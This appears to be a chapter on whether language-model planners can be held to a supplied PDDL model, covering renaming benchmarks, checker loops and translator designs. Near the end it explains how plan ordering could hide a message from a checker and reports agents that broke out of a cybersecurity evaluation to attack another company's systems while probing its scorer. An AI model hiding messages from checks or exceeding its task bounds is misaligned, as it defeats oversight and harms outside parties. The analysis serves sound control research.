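A language model can also take the planner's place. A user pastes a PDDL domain and a task into the prompt and asks for a plan. The language model then receives everything a classical planner would, but its weights also store facts from a vast amount of text, and putting a formal model in the prompt doesn't remove them.

Language models are therefore the practical test of whether people can restrict a capable system to a supplied model. If a specification in the prompt were enough, designers could write the restriction as text instead of using edited planning worlds.

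### Renaming the world

Here is the *pick* action again, with meaningless names:

```
(:action x3
  :parameters (?a - y1 ?b - y2)
  :precondition (and (x17 ?b) (x5 ?a ?b) (x9))
  :effect (and (x8 ?a)
               (not (x5 ?a ?b))
               (not (x9))))
```

Suppose all the other names in the parcel model change in the same way. A classical planner will plan as before, apart from how it breaks ties. If a language model solves fewer problems after the change, part of its earlier success came from the names, which carry information that the formal model doesn't contain.

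*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) describes this experiment with Blocksworld, a standard domain in which a hand stacks blocks on a table. One version replaced the names with random strings. Another, called Mystery Blocksworld, replaced them with real words that had the wrong meaning, so *pickup* became *attack*, *unstack* became *feast* and *handempty* became *harmony*. GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 tasks with ordinary names, one with misleading names and none with random names. *PlanBench* (2022), the benchmark built around these tasks, lists somewhat better results for GPT-4, with 26 tasks solved with misleading names and 12 with random names.

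Other models of the time showed the same pattern. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) reported in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* that Claude 3 Opus solved 356 of the ordinary tasks and none of the misleading ones. They concluded that language models were probably retrieving approximate plans from their training text instead of planning.

The first models that reasoned at length before answering did much better. According to *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of the tasks with ordinary names, but only 52.8% with misleading names and 37.3% with random names. On a set of larger tasks, its results quickly got worse even with ordinary names.

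### Frontier models against classical planners

PlanBench's tasks have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps, so they are easy for a classical planner. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compared language models with classical planners on much harder tasks, with 45 new ones in each of eight competition domains, including Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks. Each language model had one attempt per task and no tools, and the validation program VAL checked its plan. The classical planners had 30 minutes per task on one processor core. Corrêa and colleagues then repeated the test with all names replaced by random strings.

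| System | Solved with ordinary names (of 360) | Solved with random names | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical) | 234 | 234 | 0 |
| DecStar (classical) | 227 | 227 | 0 |
| LAMA (classical) | 204 | 204 | 0 |

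With ordinary names, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks than Scorpion Maidu, which won the satisficing track of the 2023 competition. With random names, Gemini came within three tasks of Scorpion Maidu's total. Some of Gemini's drop may be due to chance, because in one domain, Transport, it solved four more tasks with random names than with ordinary ones. The language models can also keep track of very long plans, and GPT-5 found a valid plan with 1,729 steps. However, they need far more computing power than the classical planners. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote much longer chains of reasoning when the names were random, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens (pieces of text), so a few of its failures may be due only to that limit.

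These results supersede the early conclusion that language models only match patterns in familiar words, but they don't show that Gemini 3.1 Pro used only the specification. Its written reasoning shows that it often worked out which domain was behind the random strings. For example, it recognized Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, from the form of the rules. It consistently identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but never the other four domains. Once it had identified Sokoban, it could use anything it had learned about the puzzle in training.

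However, recognising a domain doesn't seem to explain Gemini 3.1 Pro's success. It lost seven tasks in total in the four domains it recognised and seven in the four it didn't. So it can plan well in a domain it hasn't recognised, but renaming doesn't always stop it from recognising one.

### What a change of names can't reveal

Knowledge from outside the specification can give a planner a good strategy, such as first putting every block on the table, which Gemini 3.1 Pro often did in Blocksworld. It can also supply facts that the specification leaves out, such as the fact that vases break. A strategy is fairly harmless, much like the heuristics that language models write for classical planners. Unstated facts matter more to whether the system acts only on the supplied model, but one can't tell from a success rate which kind of knowledge helped.

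A more direct test would supply a model whose rules contradict everyday experience. *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should test AI systems on games with genuinely new rules, because superficial variations on familiar games reveal too little. Players have to discover the rules of these games by playing, so the games test learning, but designers could apply the same idea to a supplied model.

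Suppose the parcel model specified that a parcel dropped in *any* room ends up in room A. A planner looking for the shortest plan would then return five steps:

move(A, B), pick(p1, B), drop(p1, B), pick(p2, B), drop(p2, B)

A language model might return the usual eight steps, carrying each parcel through the doorway. That plan is still valid under the strange rule, so a benchmark that counts valid plans would count it as a success. But the language model may have planned for ordinary parcels instead of the ones in the specification. One such answer would prove little, because the language model might just have missed the shortcut. If it consistently preferred the familiar route, that would be hard to explain unless it was planning for ordinary parcels.

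### How names cause mistakes

In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) replaced the names in 40 Blocksworld tasks with meaningless strings in stages. Qwen 2.5-72B, an older model, solved 27 tasks with ordinary names, 19 with half the names replaced and 16 with all of them replaced. It never refused a task, but it wrote more malformed actions and more actions whose preconditions were false as names were replaced. The malformed actions suggest that part of the drop comes from copying errors, since a meaningless string is easier to miscopy than a word. With only 40 tasks, the size of the drop is also quite uncertain.

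Names chosen to cause trouble do much more damage than random ones. Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, trained a small language model to invent names that make other models fail. It earned a reward whenever a target model's plan didn't reach the goal, and a further reward for names far in meaning from the originals. A symbolic solver confirmed that every renamed task still had a solution. In one simple task, an agent has to pick up a key and unlock a door. The share of valid plans was:

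| Names | DeepSeek-R1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83% | 93% |
| Random English words | 73% | 57% |
| Misleading, from the untrained model | 63% | 70% |
| Misleading, from the trained model | 14% | 16% |

Obadinma and Zhu then asked DeepSeek-R1 to guess what each misleading name stood for. It recovered most of the meanings, including in tasks where it had failed, and it planned well once its own guesses replaced the names. So it had enough information to work out what the names stood for, but it didn't reliably use this information while planning. Some of the drop in performance may come from quirks in how these models process unusual text, rather than from the misleading meanings.

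Renaming the things in a language model's world is therefore a poor way to confine it, because the new names can make it plan badly and don't keep it from inferring what they stand for.

The newest models follow explicit rules much more reliably. Cheng and Ling (2026), in *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles*, gave seven models the rules of a 4 × 4 sliding puzzle and asked for a shortest solution, which was between 10 and 40 moves long, without tools or feedback. OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5.5 each produced 960 plans, and every plan was legal and reached the goal. But only 26.7% of Astra's plans were as short as possible, and the other two did worse. A\* with an admissible heuristic would return a shortest plan whenever it finished.

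Cheng and Ling used familiar sliding puzzles and renamed nothing in them, so their result measures how well a model follows rules, not whether it ignores its other knowledge. The perfect score also does not prove soundness. If the 960 plans were independent samples, they would still be consistent with a failure rate of about 0.3%.

### A proposer and a checker

Designers can get a guarantee by leaving the last word to another program. Kambhampati and colleagues call their version *LLM-Modulo*, and its core is a loop:

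1. The language model reads the problem and proposes a plan.
2. A checker such as VAL tests whether the plan is valid in the formal model.
3. If the plan passes, the system returns it. Otherwise the checker's objections go into the next prompt, and the language model tries again.

Suppose the language model proposes that the parcel robot pick up p1 and p2 and bring both back in one trip. The checker rejects the plan at its third step because *free* is false once the robot holds p1. The checker can include this reason in its reply.

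Kambhampati and colleagues point out that if the checker is correct, every plan the system returns reaches the goal in the model, even if the proposer is unreliable. They also report that GPT-4 couldn't replace the checker. When it checked its own answers to map-colouring problems, it rejected correct ones, and repeatedly proposing and checking answers did worse than a single attempt. That test is old, and newer models may be better at checking, but their checks still wouldn't prove that a plan is correct.

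Completeness depends on the proposer, because a checker can't return a plan that the proposer never generates. With up to 15 rounds of feedback, the loop solved 82% of tasks in Blocksworld and 70% in a delivery domain called Logistics, but only about 10% in Mystery Blocksworld. GPT-4 had solved about 4% of the Mystery tasks in one attempt. With 15 independent attempts at a 4% chance each, at least one would succeed 46% of the time, so the later proposals evidently repeated many of the earlier failures.

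The title *LLMs Can't Plan* no longer fits frontier models, but a checker still helps. A proposer that is right 99% of the time produces about one faulty plan in every hundred, which the checker catches. The loop is also useful when no fast planner exists. *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024) applies it to scheduling, and Kambhampati and colleagues applied it to travel planning, where the checks included a traveller's budget. They note that a classical planner may be orders of magnitude more efficient when it can solve the problem directly.

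The proposer doesn't have to see the formal model. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026), a successor to the earlier benchmarks, gives agents each task in ordinary language and uses a hidden PDDL model to check whether their plans are valid. The plans must satisfy the formal model, but nothing confines the agents' reasoning to it.

### A translator and a planner

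In another design, the language model translates a description of the problem in ordinary language into PDDL, and a classical planner finds the plan. Bo Liu and colleagues proposed a system of this kind, LLM+P, in 2023. Kambhampati and colleagues object that this reduces the language model to a translator and limits the system to problems the planner can express and solve.

A planner that can't represent anything outside its PDDL file suits someone who wants an agent to act only on a supplied model. The language model has no influence once the file is finished, but it can add outside knowledge while writing it. If the task description doesn't mention the robot's gripper, the language model may sensibly guess that the gripper is empty and write that in the file, and the planner will treat it as a fact. People can read and correct the file before the planner starts, and they have good reason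 to, because language models have high error rates when writing PDDL.

Translation is sensitive to names as well. Obadinma and Zhu tested LLMFP, a system in which a language model turns a task into an optimisation problem and writes code to solve it. With DeepSeek-R1 as the language model, it succeeded on 98% of the key-and-door tasks with ordinary names and on 3% with the attacker's names. Names don't affect the solver, but it can solve only the problem the language model writes down.

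The two designs offer different guarantees:

| | Language model proposes, checker decides | Language model translates, planner solves |
|---|---|---|
| Every returned plan is valid in the model | Yes, if the checker is correct | Yes, if the planner is sound |
| The system finds a plan whenever the model has one | No | Yes, if the planner is complete and has enough time |
| Only the model determines which valid plan it returns | No | Yes, apart from the planner's fixed rules and its time limit |
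| The model fits the real world | No | No |

### Choosing among valid plans

The third row matters because a problem usually has many valid plans. For example, when a vase is leaning on p1, the parcel model allows the parcels to be fetched in either order, but only one order leaves the vase unbroken. A language model that has learned about the vase from a photograph or an earlier message could choose the order that saves it or the one that breaks it. The checker would accept either plan and would have no record of why the language model chose it.

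This freedom grows quickly with the size of the problem. With a hundred parcels there are 100! possible orders, all equally short. Choosing one takes about 525 bits, which is how much the checker leaves undecided. The order of the deliveries could therefore encode a message of about 65 characters for anyone who knew the code, though none of these studies observed a language model doing this.

If the checker doesn't require a shortest plan, the proposer can also include unnecessary actions. Astra's solutions to the sliding puzzles were about eight moves longer than necessary on average. Those moves are merely wasteful in a puzzle, but a valid parcel plan with eight extra actions in a building could include several more trips past the vase.

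Designers can remove some of this freedom. A separate program could shuffle the order of the parcels after the check, since every order works in the model. Designers could also reject any plan that isn't the shortest, but this would have rejected nearly three quarters of Astra's solutions. The checker would also need to know the shortest length, and a classical planner that can calculate it can usually produce the plan too, which leaves little for the language model to do.

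### Instructions instead of a restricted model

A checker can hold an agent to a model only if every action must pass through the checker. Many language-model agents act by running programs on real computers, and their designers rely partly on instructions to keep the agents within their task.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents left the bounds of a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked another company's systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that their apparent motive was to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. The scorer wasn't part of their assigned task, but unlike the parcel planner, the agents could represent it and reason about it.

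The case resembles Michael Cohen's magic box example, in which an agent investigates where its reward comes from, although trying to understand a scorer differs from trying to take control of it. A single incident can't show how often agents ignore their bounds, and the evaluation didn't test formal models. But the incident illustrates why an instruction is a poor substitute for a restricted model. Telling an agent to use only certain facts adds a sentence to its input but doesn't remove its other knowledge, and whether it follows the instruction depends on its training.

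For a restriction to hold regardless of what the agent knows, a program outside the language model has to enforce it by carrying out only the actions on a list and giving the agent no other way to act. Such a list is easy to write for a robot with ten actions. For an agent that can write and run its own programs, "run a program" is a single entry, but its effects depend on what the program does.
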